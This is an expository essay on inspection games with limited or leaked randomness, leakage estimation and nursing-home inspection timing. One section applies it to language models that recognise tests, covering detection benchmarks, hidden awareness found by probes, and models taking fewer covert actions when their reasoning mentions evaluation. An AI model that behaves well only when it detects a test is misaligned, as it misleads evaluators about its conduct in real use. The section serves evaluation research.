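J(h) = max min Σ P(a) u(a, b),

where u(a, b) is the inspector's payoff when it takes action a and the inspectee takes action b. The sum runs over the inspector's actions, the minimum is over the inspectee's actions, and the maximum is over mixes P with entropy of at most h.

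In the two-site game, the inspector's payoff is 1 if it visits the site of the violation and 0 otherwise. An inspector that goes north with probability p catches at least the smaller of p and 1 − p of all violations. With a full bit of entropy, it can toss a fair coin and catch half. With half a bit, the most even split it can achieve is 11% to 89%, so J(0.5) is 11%.

Over many rounds, the inspector can raise its detection rate above 11% with the same average entropy. It can toss a fair coin in half the rounds, which uses one bit each time, and always go north in the others. The inspectee then escapes in every fixed round and in half of the random ones, so the detection rate is 25%. The concave envelope of J, written J_cav, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below J. It gives the best average detection rate that the inspector can achieve by dividing its rounds between two levels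 of entropy. In the two-site game, J_cav(h) = h/2 for h up to one bit.

| Entropy per round (bits) | J: same mix every round | J_cav: some rounds random, others fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 21% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

### From an entropy budget to a leaky source

Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, studied a player that may randomize as it likes within a total budget. They measured the budget by strategic entropy, which is the largest entropy that the record of play can have against any fixed plan of the opponent. If the budget is h bits per round for n rounds, the average payoff that the player can guarantee lies between

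J_cav(h) − (v − v₀)/n and J_cav(h),

where v is the value of one round with unlimited randomness and v₀ is the best payoff the player can secure with none. The small loss arises because the player can't always divide a whole number of rounds in the ideal proportion. In the two-site game, it amounts to at most half a detection over the entire game.

A real source of randomness is less flexible than a budget because it supplies only a little at a time and may be biased, like a coin that lands heads only 11% of the time. In *How to play with a biased coin?*, Gossner and Vieille (2002) proved that these limits make no difference in the long run if the source is private. The value of the repeated game is then J_cav(H(X)), so only the entropy of the source matters. The biased coin has half a bit of entropy per toss. An inspector that goes north whenever the coin lands heads catches 11% of violations,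 but one that converts the tosses into fair ones can approach 25%.

The inspector has to convert biased tosses into fair bits efficiently. John von Neumann's method is to toss the coin twice, count heads-then-tails as one result and tails-then-heads as the other, and start again if the two tosses match. The two results are equally likely whatever the bias. But with the 11% coin, fewer than one pair in five is usable, which yields about 0.1 fair bits per toss. The inspector would then catch only 5% of violations, less than by using the biased coin directly. To approach 25%, it must process long blocks of tosses together.

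*Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) adds the leak to the model and proves that the long-run value is J_cav(H(X|Y)). The value therefore depends on the leak only through H(X|Y), the entropy left in the inspector's random source X after the inspectee sees the leaked information Y. If the inspector tosses a fair coin each round and the inspectee learns each result with probability one half, H(X|Y) is 0.5 bits, and the detection rate falls from 50% to 25%.

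Valizadeh and Gohari show that the long-run detection rate would not rise if the inspector knew which tosses had leaked, even though it could then discard them and use the rest. The rate depends on the conditional entropy H(X|Y), which stays the same because telling the inspector the value of Y does not change the inspectee's uncertainty about X.

### Extraction in blocks

To reach this rate, the inspector divides the rounds into long blocks. During each block, it collects values from the source and converts them into a shorter string that the inspectee can't predict, a process called randomness extraction. It uses this string to choose its actions in the next block.

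Suppose each block has 1,000 rounds and the inspectee learns about half of the tosses. For each bit it wants to extract, the inspector picks a large group of tosses and notes whether the number of heads in the group is odd or even. If the group contains even one toss that the inspectee hasn't seen, the inspectee can only guess the answer. The groups must also differ enough that the inspectee can't combine several answers to work out another. Groups picked at random will almost always meet this condition, provided the inspector extracts well under as many bits as there are unseen tosses. The inspector can pick the groups once, before the game starts, and even publish them.

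From 1,000 tosses, the inspector might extract 400 bits. In the next block, it uses them to choose a site at random in 400 rounds and goes north in the other 600, so it catches violations in 20% of rounds. It must wait for the next block because it can't count the heads in a group until it has seen all the tosses. Since each block uses tosses from the one before, observing earlier blocks doesn't help the inspectee.

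In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Valizadeh and Gohari (2019) bound the error in this kind of extraction. Let A be the string of actions the inspector would like to play. For any order α from 1 to 2, some fixed rule for converting X into actions keeps the total variation distance from the ideal, in which the inspectee's trace is independent of A, to at most

2^(−(1 − 1/α)(H_α(X|Y) − H_{1/α}(A) + 2)).

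The entropies are Rényi's and Arimoto's, computed here for whole blocks. In the example, with α = 2, the 1,000 tosses have a conditional entropy of about 457 bits, and the 400 extracted bits have an entropy of 400 bits. The distance is therefore below two in a billion, too small to affect detection in practice.

No other method can beat J_cav(H(X|Y)). The inspectee can always violate at the site that the inspector seems less likely to visit, given all the traces and visits so far. In the two-site game, this limits the chance of detection in each round to half the entropy that remains in the inspector's choice. By the chain rule, these entropies add up to no more than the entropy left in the source, which is H(X|Y) per round, so each secret bit can produce at most half a detection on average. The same proof works for other games with J_cav in place of h/2, using the concavity of J_cav to average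 over rounds.

The inspector doesn't need to know exactly how much has leaked in this example. Suppose it extracts 400 bits per block, but the inspectee has seen 700 of the block's 1,000 tosses. About the first 300 random visits remain unpredictable. By then, the inspectee can work out the unseen tosses and predict the last 100 visits. Detection falls to 15%, the most any method could achieve with only 0.3 secret bits per round.

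### How long the long run is

The inspector loses some detection because it has no extracted bits for the first block. With ten blocks of 1,000 rounds, the average detection rate is 18% instead of 20%. Longer blocks make extraction more efficient. From a million tosses, the inspector could safely extract 495,000 bits and catch 24.75% of violations, but only after a first block of a million rounds.

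Valizadeh and Gohari balance these losses to prove that the gap between the best guaranteed payoff over n rounds and the long-run value shrinks at least as fast as √(log n)/n^(1/4). Halving this bound takes more than 16 times as many rounds. An inspector that checks a site once a week would not get close to the long-run value in any practical amount of time by using blocks of this kind.

An inspector that generates its whole list of tosses before the first round doesn't have to wait for a block to finish. The gap then shrinks at least as fast as √(log n)/√n, and at that rate halving it takes a little over four times as many rounds. If the source also has more entropy left after the leak than the one-round equilibrium requires, the gap shrinks exponentially. Preparing the list in advance is therefore better for most inspectors, even though the inspectee could then see part of it early.

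### A leaked source and a leaked action

The detection rate depends on whether the leak comes before or after the last step in calculating which site to audit. If half a bit leaks from a one-bit source, the inspector can still catch 25% of violations. The rate can fall to 11% if the half bit leaks from the choice of site itself, because the inspectee then receives a hint that correctly identifies the site to be audited 89% of the time, and violates at the other one.

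An inspector whose source of randomness leaks can, before acting, concentrate the remaining secrecy in some rounds and leave the others predictable. Each fully secret choice is worth half a detection, so the loss is proportional to the number of bits leaked. When the action itself leaks, the inspector can no longer do this. A hint in every round makes every choice partly predictable, and a small amount of entropy spread over many rounds is worth much less than the same amount concentrated in a few fair coin tosses.

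As before, a clerk who reveals some visits completely does less harm than a steady hint. Revealing half of the visits leaks the same half bit per round on average, but leaves detection at 25%. In general, if H bits of uncertainty about the action remain on average, detection in the two-site game lies between J(H) and J_cav(H). With a source leak, an inspector that processes its randomness well can always approach J_cav. The difference is largest for small leaks. Over 1,000 rounds, a leak of 0.01 bits per round from the source would reduce detections by about five in the long-run limit, while the same leak from the actions can reduce them by 59, by the square-root bound.

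If an inspector's source supplies more randomness than the inspector needs, the excess can leak without reducing long-run detection. The earlier inspector, which covers four of eight sites at random, chooses among 70 possible sets and so uses 6.13 bits per round. It could also catch half of all violations with a single bit, by tossing a coin between sites 1–4 and sites 5–8. A source with 6.13 bits per round could therefore leak 5.13 of them without lowering the long-run detection rate. If the action leaks instead, a single bit can cut that rate from 50% to 21% when the inspector chooses among all 70 sets, and to zero when it tosses the coin.

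The two kinds of leak therefore call for different plans. Alon and colleagues recommend plans that overlap when actions leak, while an inspector who has little secret randomness and faces a source leak should use the mix that needs the least entropy. Valizadeh and Gohari also study how to find that mix, which can be hard in large games because the candidates are the corners of the set of suitable mixes, and the number of corners can grow exponentially.

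The same method helps the inspector in the running example, which audits 20% of the time and faces an inspectee that can comply. Its independent draws use 0.722 bits per period. It could deter every violation with only 0.624 bits by auditing openly in 4% of periods and auditing secretly with probability 1/6 in the rest. The source can therefore leak up to 0.098 bits per period without making the inspector worse off in the long run. If it leaks 0.153 bits, as much as the sign outside the hotel, the inspector has too little randomness left to deter violations in every period. It must openly skip audits in about 7% of periods, which earns the inspectee 0.07 per period on average. The sign earns the inspectee 0.32 because it is evidence about the finished decision.

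An inspector can sometimes turn an action leak into a source leak by changing the order of its work. If many people need access to the stored random numbers, the inspector should calculate the schedule from them as late as possible and show the schedule to as few people as possible. Extraction offers no protection once the inspector's visible actions reveal the schedule, for example when its car is parked outside the hotel.

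### Short seeds and computing power

An inspector might start with a short random seed and expand it with a program instead of collecting randomness throughout the game. The results so far allow the inspectee unlimited computing power, and against such an opponent the expansion doesn't help, because a schedule generated from a 128-bit seed has at most 128 bits of entropy, however long it is. Over 10,000 rounds of the two-site game, the inspector can expect at most 64 detections, compared with 5,000 if it tosses a fair coin each round.

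Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2018) show in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* that if every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game requires a player to use at least β random bits, every equilibrium of the n-round game requires that player to use at least nβ. Their theorem also covers other games in which no equilibrium gives either player more than the lowest payoff its opponent can hold it to. The one-round inspection game of Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang meets this condition. In its equilibrium, the inspector checks with probability 2/3, which takes 0.918 random bits, so any equilibrium over 1,000 rounds requires the inspector to use at least 918 bits.

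Some games need much less randomness. Hubáček and colleagues describe one in which two players can cooperate without randomizing until the last round, when each tosses a single coin. Each player knows that the other would punish any earlier deviation, so neither deviates. Arthaud (2023) later proved in *Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness* that either a repeated game has equilibria that need only a fixed amount of randomness, however many rounds there are, or in every equilibrium at least one player needs an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

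A short random seed can be enough if the inspectee's computing power is limited. A pseudorandom generator expands such a seed into a long string that no efficient method can distinguish from truly random bits. An inspectee restricted to efficient methods could then predict the visits only slightly better than if they were coin tosses, so the inspector would still catch close to half of all violations. Such generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that either exists, although much of modern cryptography assumes they do.

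Hubáček and colleagues prove that if one-way functions don't exist, even an inspectee with limited computing power can exploit an inspector whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The inspectee starts by playing its own safe mixed strategy while a learning algorithm studies the inspector's past actions. When the algorithm can predict the next action well enough, the inspectee exploits the prediction. The number of rounds it needs to observe is proportional to the length of the inspector's random seed.

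The proof guarantees the inspectee a profit in only one round, so the inspectee's average gain may be very small in a long game. Hubáček and colleagues leave open whether an efficient inspectee could profit in a fixed share of rounds, as one with unlimited computing power can. So even if generators fail in theory, detection may not collapse to 64 in 10,000.

An inspectee with more computing power or better algorithms may still break a particular generator. Mutual information doesn't measure this risk, because by that measure a few hundred past visits usually reveal the whole 128-bit seed, whether the generator is secure or broken. The inspector is protected by the difficulty of using that information. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum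 standards. An inspectee can also record past audits until someone discovers a better attack, and then predict future audits if the inspector is still using the same seed.

A large partial leak reduces detection more when the inspector uses a seed than when the inspector uses a long list of coin tosses. If 100 of every 128 tosses on the list leak, the inspector can still catch about 11% of violations in the long run. If 100 bits of a 128-bit seed leak, about 268 million candidates remain, few enough for an ordinary computer to test against past visits, and detection falls to almost nothing. A leak of only a few bits would make this search only slightly easier.

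Most inspectors can avoid this risk because they need so little randomness. Choosing between two sites 10,000 times takes 10,000 random bits, or 1,250 bytes. The inspector in the running example needs 37.5 bits for a year of weekly draws, so 128 truly random bits, used directly instead of as a seed, would last more than three years.

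## Estimating leakage from data, and why low estimates do not prove safety

The inspector in the worked example knows that the sign appears with probability 0.6 before an audit and 0.1 otherwise. A real inspector would have to estimate these probabilities by logging what an observer could have seen in each period. Because it knows its own past draws, it can sort the entries into periods with and without an audit and compare the two groups.

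When audits are rare, the log gains examples of them slowly. A year of weekly draws gives about 10 weeks with audits and 42 without. If the sign appeared in 6 of the 10 and 4 of the 42, the estimated total variation distance D between traces with and without an audit would be about 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.82.

### Counting traces

The simplest method is a plug-in estimate, which puts the observed frequencies into the formula for D or mutual information as if they were the true probabilities. This estimate is too high on average, because chance alone makes the traces from audit and non-audit periods differ. Suppose an inspector logs 500 periods, 100 of them with an audit, and sorts the traces into 20 equally common kinds unrelated to audits. The true leak is zero, but the plug-in estimates average about 0.19 for D and 0.03 bits for mutual information.

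*Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves that, for a version of D that adds random noise to every trace, the average plug-in estimate is never below the true value. The same holds for D itself because D is a convex function of the frequencies, so random errors in the frequencies cannot lower the estimate on average.

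To see how much of an estimate is noise, the inspector can repeatedly shuffle the "audit" labels in its log at random and recalculate the estimate each time. If the estimate from the real labels is no higher than those from the shuffled labels, the log contains no evidence of a leak. As Hore and Barber point out, this doesn't show that the audited and unaudited groups are alike, because it is easy to miss a real difference in a small log.

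Overestimating leakage is the safer error, but the estimate becomes useless when there are many possible traces. For example, an inspector who logs delays to the millisecond may never record the same delay twice, and the plug-in estimate of D is then 1 whether or not the delays reveal anything.

### Estimating the guesser's error

*F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) estimates how often the best possible guesser would still be wrong about the secret after seeing the trace. One minus this error rate is the posterior vulnerability, so the estimate also gives the min-entropy leakage. The method needs only a record of secrets and traces, not knowledge of how the traces arise.

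A guesser that works by counting picks the draw that appeared most often with each trace in the log. If a trace isn't in the log, the guesser can only pick the most common draw overall, so it misses most of the leak when there are many possible traces. A nearest-neighbor guesser instead uses the most similar trace in the log. This would suit the permit office that takes longer when it plans a site visit, since a delay of 50 hours means much the same as one of 51.

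In one simulation with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible traces, the nearest-neighbor method needed 333 examples for an accurate estimate, while counting needed 35,016. The nearest-neighbor method had no advantage when the traces followed no pattern, and it needed more examples than counting in a system that Cherubin and colleagues designed to make it perform badly. They show that no method can guarantee accuracy from a fixed number of examples in every system. They therefore recommend running several methods and using the one whose estimate stabilizes fastest.

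When audits are rare, the estimated min-entropy leakage can be zero even if the inspectee can profit, as with the weaker sign. The inspector can avoid this by weighting audited and unaudited periods equally, which gives an estimate of D.

### Why a classifier gives only a lower bound

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to predict the draw from the trace. If it flags a share t of the periods with an audit and a share f of the others, then

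D ≥ t − f,

because D is a maximum over all events, and a flag is one of them. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) writes the bound as D ≥ 1 − 2R, where R is the classifier's error rate when both kinds of period are equally common. The bound falls short of the true D by exactly twice the difference between R and the lowest possible error rate. The inspector doesn't know the lowest possible error rate, so it can't tell how large the shortfall is.

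Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, subtract a margin for sampling error from the estimate. Suppose a classifier flags 60 of 100 audited periods and 40 of 400 unaudited ones, none of which it saw in training. The estimate is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the inspector can be 95% confident that D is at least 0.42.

Even a good classifier can miss a difference if the inspector uses the wrong cutoff. Michel and Näf simulated two groups of 10,000 records that differed only because about 1% of the second group came from another source. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, their classifier flagged 4,879 records in the first group and 4,850 in the second, which gives no evidence of a difference. At a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 13 and 75, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

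A classifier that uses the wrong features can miss a complete leak. In the earlier example with the red and blue cars, an inspector who tested the color and the parking place separately would estimate D as 0, although its true value is 1.

### Limits without assumptions

Better statistics can't turn these lower bounds into upper bounds. Hore and Barber prove this for traces on a continuous scale, such as exact times. Any method that gives a valid 95% upper bound on D for all distributions must return the useless answer of 1 at least 95% of the time, even if the two distributions are identical. No exact time occurs twice, however long the log is, so the inspector can't rule out that some times occur only before audits and others only when no audit is coming.

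If the number of possible traces, K, is finite, an accurate estimate is possible but may need a lot of data. Hore and Barber cite results showing that the number of records must be well above K/log K, which is about 72,000 when K is a million. Only distinguishing a D of zero from some fixed larger value takes on the order of K^(2/3) records, or 10,000 for the same K.

Large leaks are also hard to prove. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider methods that give a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and are right at least 99% of the time for every distribution. They prove that, with probability at least 96%, such a bound is no higher than

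2 ln N + 5 nats.

For 1,000 samples, this is 27 bits, and for a million it is 47.

The proof relies on a leak never exceeding the entropy of the secret, so proving a large leak also proves a large entropy. But N draws from many more than N² equally likely values will rarely contain a repeat, so the sample looks the same whether there are a few times N² values or vastly more. The sample therefore can't be used to prove an entropy much above the logarithm of N².

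This limit matters for whole schedules, but not for a single yes-or-no draw, which can't leak more than one bit. If a clerk leaked every two-year schedule of 104 weekly coin tosses in full, an inspector would need records of more than 300 trillion schedules to prove a leak of 104 bits without assumptions. If the inspector can assume that the draws are independent and that each trace depends only on its own week, it can estimate the leak for one week and multiply by 104.

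### When an upper bound is possible

An inspector can find an upper bound on leakage if there are few possible traces. In the log, where the only traces are "sign" and "no sign", signs appear in 60 of 100 audited periods and 40 of 400 unaudited ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval for D of 0.40 to 0.60. If D is 0.60, the audit rate is 0.2 and the penalty is 5, the trace can add at most 0.58 per period to the inspectee's gain.

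Bounding the leak in bits can require far more data. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a formula that works for any finite number of possible draws and traces. For a yes-or-no draw and two possible traces, the formula requires about 265,000 periods to estimate the leak to within 0.1 bits at 95% confidence. The paper also gives a tighter method that uses the observed frequencies.

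Rare traces are a problem even when the list of traces is short. If an informant's report of "no audit" never appears in 400 unaudited periods, the inspector can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability in such a period is below 0.75%. A probability just under that limit would still allow an occasional safe violation. Any upper bound also covers only the traces in the log, so it doesn't account for a phone call that the inspector didn't know anyone could overhear.

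Paired runs give an upper bound on D even for complicated traces. D is the smallest share of one distribution that would have to change to turn it into the other. So if an inspector can run the same period twice, once with an audit and once without, D is at most the probability that the two traces differ. This is easy with software, though not with physical behavior such as parking a car outside a hotel. Suppose an inspector tests its scheduling program on 1,000 pairs of runs, keeping all inputs and random numbers the same within each pair except the audit draw. If the visible output differs in three pairs, D is below 0.8% with 95% confidence.

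An inspector who knows the mechanism behind the traces can calculate the channel without sampling. Cherubin and colleagues note that this is often impractical because systems are large or contain unknown factors. But partial knowledge can be enough to bound the leak. If everything that reaches the inspectee depends on the draw only through one yes-or-no flag, the leak can't exceed one bit.

The inspector can also add random noise from a distribution it knows. Hore and Barber show that blurring every trace with such noise makes it possible to compute valid upper bounds on D for the blurred traces, without any assumptions about the originals. For example, a permit office could add a random delay to every reply and then estimate how much the delayed replies reveal. The bound holds only if builders can't find out how long each reply would have taken without the added delay.

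### An inspectee that reads traces better

Without such knowledge, a low estimate may result from a poor test or a small leak. Suppose the inspector's classifier is right 55% of the time when both kinds of period are equally common. Then D is at least 0.10. An inspector who took 0.10 as the true value would conclude that the traces can add no more than about 0.10 per period to the inspectee's gain. But an inspectee that has noticed the sign outside the hotel is right 75% of the time and gains 0.32.

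The inspector could check its test by planting a known leak in the log, but this would show only that the test detects leaks of that kind. It could also hire someone better at reading traces, but this can only raise the lower bound on leakage, and the inspectee may still be better at reading them.

### Language models that recognize tests

Researchers have measured this kind of leak in tests of language models. Developers and outside evaluators run these tests to look for harmful behavior, and they rely on the results to predict what the models will do in ordinary use. Here the tester is the inspector, the model is the inspectee, the draw is whether a conversation is a test, and the trace is everything the model reads in that conversation. A model that recognizes tests could behave well only during them.

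The usual measure of recognition is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A model or classifier scores each conversation on how much it looks like a test. The AUROC, written A, is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

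The AUROC can be converted into limits on D for the score. The curve plots t, the share of tests above a cutoff, against f, the share of ordinary conversations above it. Since t can't exceed f + D or 1, the area under the curve is at most 1/2 + D − D²/2, a bound that Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, apply to programs that detect machine-written text. Solving for D gives

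D ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − A)).

For the other side, Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, shows that A − 1/2 is an average of t − f over all cutoffs. If the curve is concave, the largest value of t − f is D. The curve then lies on or above the two straight lines that join this point to the corners of the graph, and the area under those lines is (1 + D)/2. Therefore

D ≤ 2A − 1.

The curve is concave exactly when a higher score never makes a test less likely, as *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) explains. Without this condition, the upper limit may not hold. For example, if tests got only very high or very low scores and ordinary conversations got middling ones, A could be 0.5 even though the score separated the two groups perfectly.

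*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Newer versions of each company's models did better than older ones, so later models will probably score higher still. The paper also describes the first large measurement, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, in which nine models reached up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

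| Score | AUROC | Lowest possible D | Highest D if the curve is concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sign in the worked example | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Best result in 2025, all transcripts | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Best result in 2025, agent tasks | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Lowest of 12 models in 2026 | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Highest of 12 models in 2026 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The 2025 and 2026 rows use different transcripts and questions, so they don't show a trend. A D of 0.53 means a model could use the score to misbehave 53 percentage points more often in ordinary use than in tests. The last column is a limit on what this score reveals, but the transcripts themselves may reveal more, so no AUROC gives an upper bound on what a model could tell from them.

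Li and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as giving an upper bound on awareness. They reason that a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They acknowledge that this assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. Their results also show that a measurement can come out too low, since using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08.

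The estimates also depend on the choice of transcripts. Every model in one of their experiments rated conversations written by one Claude model as the most like ordinary use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. Their ordinary conversations come from public collections, which may differ from a developer's real traffic. The lower bounds on D therefore apply to these transcripts and might differ for the tests and conversations a particular model sees.

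### What a model's answers leave out

Testers often check whether a model says it is being tested. In August, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared such statements with the internal activity of six open models. At each model's best layer, a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to internal activity) separated tests from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, which corresponds to a D of at least 0.22. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it was aware of being tested.

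The probe's score also hardly predicted which outputs would mention a test. The mutual information between the score and such mentions was below 0.04 nats, and a probe using a random direction gave nearly the same figure. A tester who read only the outputs would therefore have missed most of what the probe detected. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares stated awareness in tests and in ordinary use, likewise cautions that a lack of stated awareness is not evidence that a model is unaware.

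*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap. Among 37 open models asked to classify transcripts, the best AUROC was 0.714. Rewording the prompts pushed the models' answers below chance, but probes of their internal activity still had an AUROC above 0.98, which implies a D of at least 0.8. A model's internal activity depends only on the model and the prompt, so the reworded prompts must still have contained the information the probes used.

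Some of these models recognized the format of tests rather than their purpose. When Nayan and colleagues varied the two separately in a set of prompts, one model's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508. The earlier score is therefore a poor guide to how the model would do on tests in a new format. But if a tester's real tests all have the familiar format, a model can still use that format to recognize them.

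A model may also combine evidence from many texts. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if D is 0.1 for a single text, the best possible AUROC is about 0.6, but it approaches 1 with enough independent texts from the same source. Scoring short extracts one at a time can therefore greatly understate what a model could learn from a long series of them.

### From recognition to behavior

In February 2026, a paper offered a limit on how far a model's behavior in tests can differ from its behavior in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, assigns every action a loss between 0 and B, and proves that the difference in expected loss between the two settings is at most

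B√(2I),

where I is the mutual information, in nats, between the setting and everything the model has observed. The proof assumes that tests and ordinary use are equally likely, and that the setting affects the model's actions only through what it has observed. It also requires the same action to have the same loss in both settings. This is the earlier square-root bound on D for an audit rate of 50%, multiplied by B.

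A tester needs an upper bound on I to use the formula as a guarantee, but classifiers provide only lower bounds. For the highest-scoring model in EvalDetectBench, D is at least 0.53, which means that at least 0.21 bits leak when the two settings are equally common. The formula therefore can't limit the difference to less than about 0.54B, and the true leak may be larger. To guarantee a difference below 1% of B with the formula, the tester would have to prove that less than 0.0001 bits leak.

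Because I is generally too hard to calculate for long conversations, Santos-Grueiro uses a probe as a substitute and trains models until the probe can no longer tell the settings apart. In one experiment, a model had learned to agree with a false claim when the user appeared to be a flat-earther. During this training, the probe's accuracy fell to chance, but the model kept agreeing until the training pressure was about twice as strong. Santos-Grueiro therefore treats a failed probe as evidence that the information is harder to extract, not that it is gone.

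A large D shows that a model could behave differently in tests, not that it does. With a penalty of 10, for example, the inspectee complied whether or not it saw the sign. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. It cites one study that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only five of 25 models, and another in which stated awareness had little effect on behavior.

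Other experiments found larger effects. When Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess their responses, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling them that the situation was real reduced it further, to 12.2%, so the models weren't simply behaving better whenever they expected a test. In tests described in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), models took covert actions less often when their reasoning mentioned being evaluated. When researchers suppressed that reasoning, covert actions could increase.

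## What inspectees do when inspection timing is predictable

Every inspectee can observe how much time has passed since its last inspection. Researchers rarely see how inspectees use this information, because most compliance records come from the inspections themselves. A few studies have found other sources, such as payroll records and satellite measurements, that also cover periods when no inspector is present.

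### The inspection cycle in nursing homes

*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) studies US nursing homes. State agencies inspect them without notice, but federal rules require a visit at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. As a result, 74% of inspections fall 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. The chance of an inspection in a given week is close to zero until about week 35 and then rises steeply.

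Gandhi and colleagues measured nursing homes' effort from 2017 to 2019 by combining daily payroll records of staff hours with signs of good care, such as the share of patients who don't receive antipsychotic drugs. They compared each home with itself at different points in the inspection cycle. Effort jumps during an inspection and stays somewhat high for about 20 weeks, when inspectors may return to check that the home has corrected its violations. It is lowest in the middle of the cycle and rises again as the next inspection approaches.

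Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks follow the same pattern. An increase in effort of one standard deviation is associated with 5.4% lower mortality. But outside inspection weeks, average effort varies over the cycle by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, which corresponds to a change in mortality of about 1% or less.

The survival rates that Gandhi and colleagues predict from patients' earlier medical records hardly change over the cycle, so a change in the mix of patients probably doesn't explain this pattern. Survival over a full year shows a similar pattern, which means the extra mid-cycle deaths are not just deaths that would otherwise have happened a few weeks later. In states with shorter inspection cycles, homes increase their effort more as the next inspection approaches, which suggests that they are responding to the inspection schedule.

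### Elapsed time or tip-offs

Homes might also learn exact dates from someone inside the agency. Gandhi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this is common. First, homes do slightly worse when an inspection comes early, with about 0.1 more violations for an inspection ten weeks sooner, even though a home that knew the date could have prepared for it. Second, staffing doesn't jump until the inspectors arrive. The researchers had to obtain the start dates through a freedom-of-information request. The public files give only end dates, and the jump looks like advance preparation in those files because it comes before the inspection ends.

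Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, tracked the jump in staffing day by day. On the peak day, a nursing home's nurses work 10.2 more hours in total than usual, and its nurse assistants work 6.6 more. Homes also admit 9% fewer patients and temporarily discharge 4% more, mostly to hospitals, which leaves more staff per remaining patient. Nearly all of these changes end the day after the inspection ends. An inspection lasts about five days, so a home has time to react to the inspectors' arrival even if it had no warning.

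Chen and Dillender are less sure that homes get no warning. The federal agency told them that the recorded start dates are unreliable because some inspections begin later than planned, so preparation before the inspectors arrived would look like a reaction to their arrival. Temporary discharges and vaccinations also peak earlier than staffing does, which hints that some homes prepare in advance. A few homes may therefore get tip-offs. But effort starts to rise months before many inspections, which the time since the last inspection can explain and a few days' warning can't.

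Nursing homes add staff during inspections, so inspectors see them at their best, but the results still help to rank them. Chen and Dillender estimate that staying at a home with an above-median inspection rating lowers a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points. The ratings predict survival better among homes that add fewer staff during inspections.

### What random timing might change

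Gandhi and colleagues built a model in which each home weighs the cost of effort against the violations an inspection would find. They fitted it to the observed cycle, then simulated the effect of other schedules with the same average frequency of one inspection every 53 weeks.

| Timing of inspections | Lives saved per year, compared with no inspections | Regulators' information about quality |
|---|---|---|
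| Exactly every 53 weeks | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current pattern | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same chance every week | 978 | 54.8% |

In the model, unpredictable timing saves 10% more lives than the current pattern, the same increase that 10% more inspections would produce. Fully predictable timing saves 12.9% fewer lives than the current pattern. The model also measures how much regulators know about a home's quality in an average week, on a scale from 0% (what they would know without inspections) to 100% (exact knowledge). Unpredictable timing reduces their information by 2.7% because some homes go a long time without a visit and their last result becomes out of date.

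The inspection cycle and the changes in effort and survival were measured. The figures for lives and information come from the model, because the homes in the data never faced fully random timing. The data do show the main reason for the gain, which is that effort rises with the risk of inspection, but by less and less as the risk grows. A small risk every week therefore produces more effort on average than a large risk concentrated in a few months.

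The size of the gain is less certain than the published margins suggest. An earlier version of *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) put it at 12.2%, or about 104 lives a year, and the loss from full predictability at 16.5%. The newer estimate is 92 lives, with a 95% confidence interval of 88 to 96. That interval covers the statistical uncertainty in the model's parameters, but the estimate of 104 from six months earlier falls outside it.

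Fully random timing would also break the current rules. If each week had a 1 in 53 chance of an inspection, about 29% of the intervals between inspections would exceed the 15-month maximum. Regulators would have to give up that maximum or find a schedule that stays within it.

### The schedule in bits

A hypothetical example, not drawn from the nursing-home data, shows how much elapsed time can reveal. Suppose the interval between inspections is equally likely to be any whole number of weeks from 40 to 60. With 21 possibilities, the interval's entropy is log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. If the inspector instead has a 2% chance of visiting each week, regardless of past visits, the average interval is still 50 weeks, but its entropy is 7.1 bits, the most that any schedule with that average can have.

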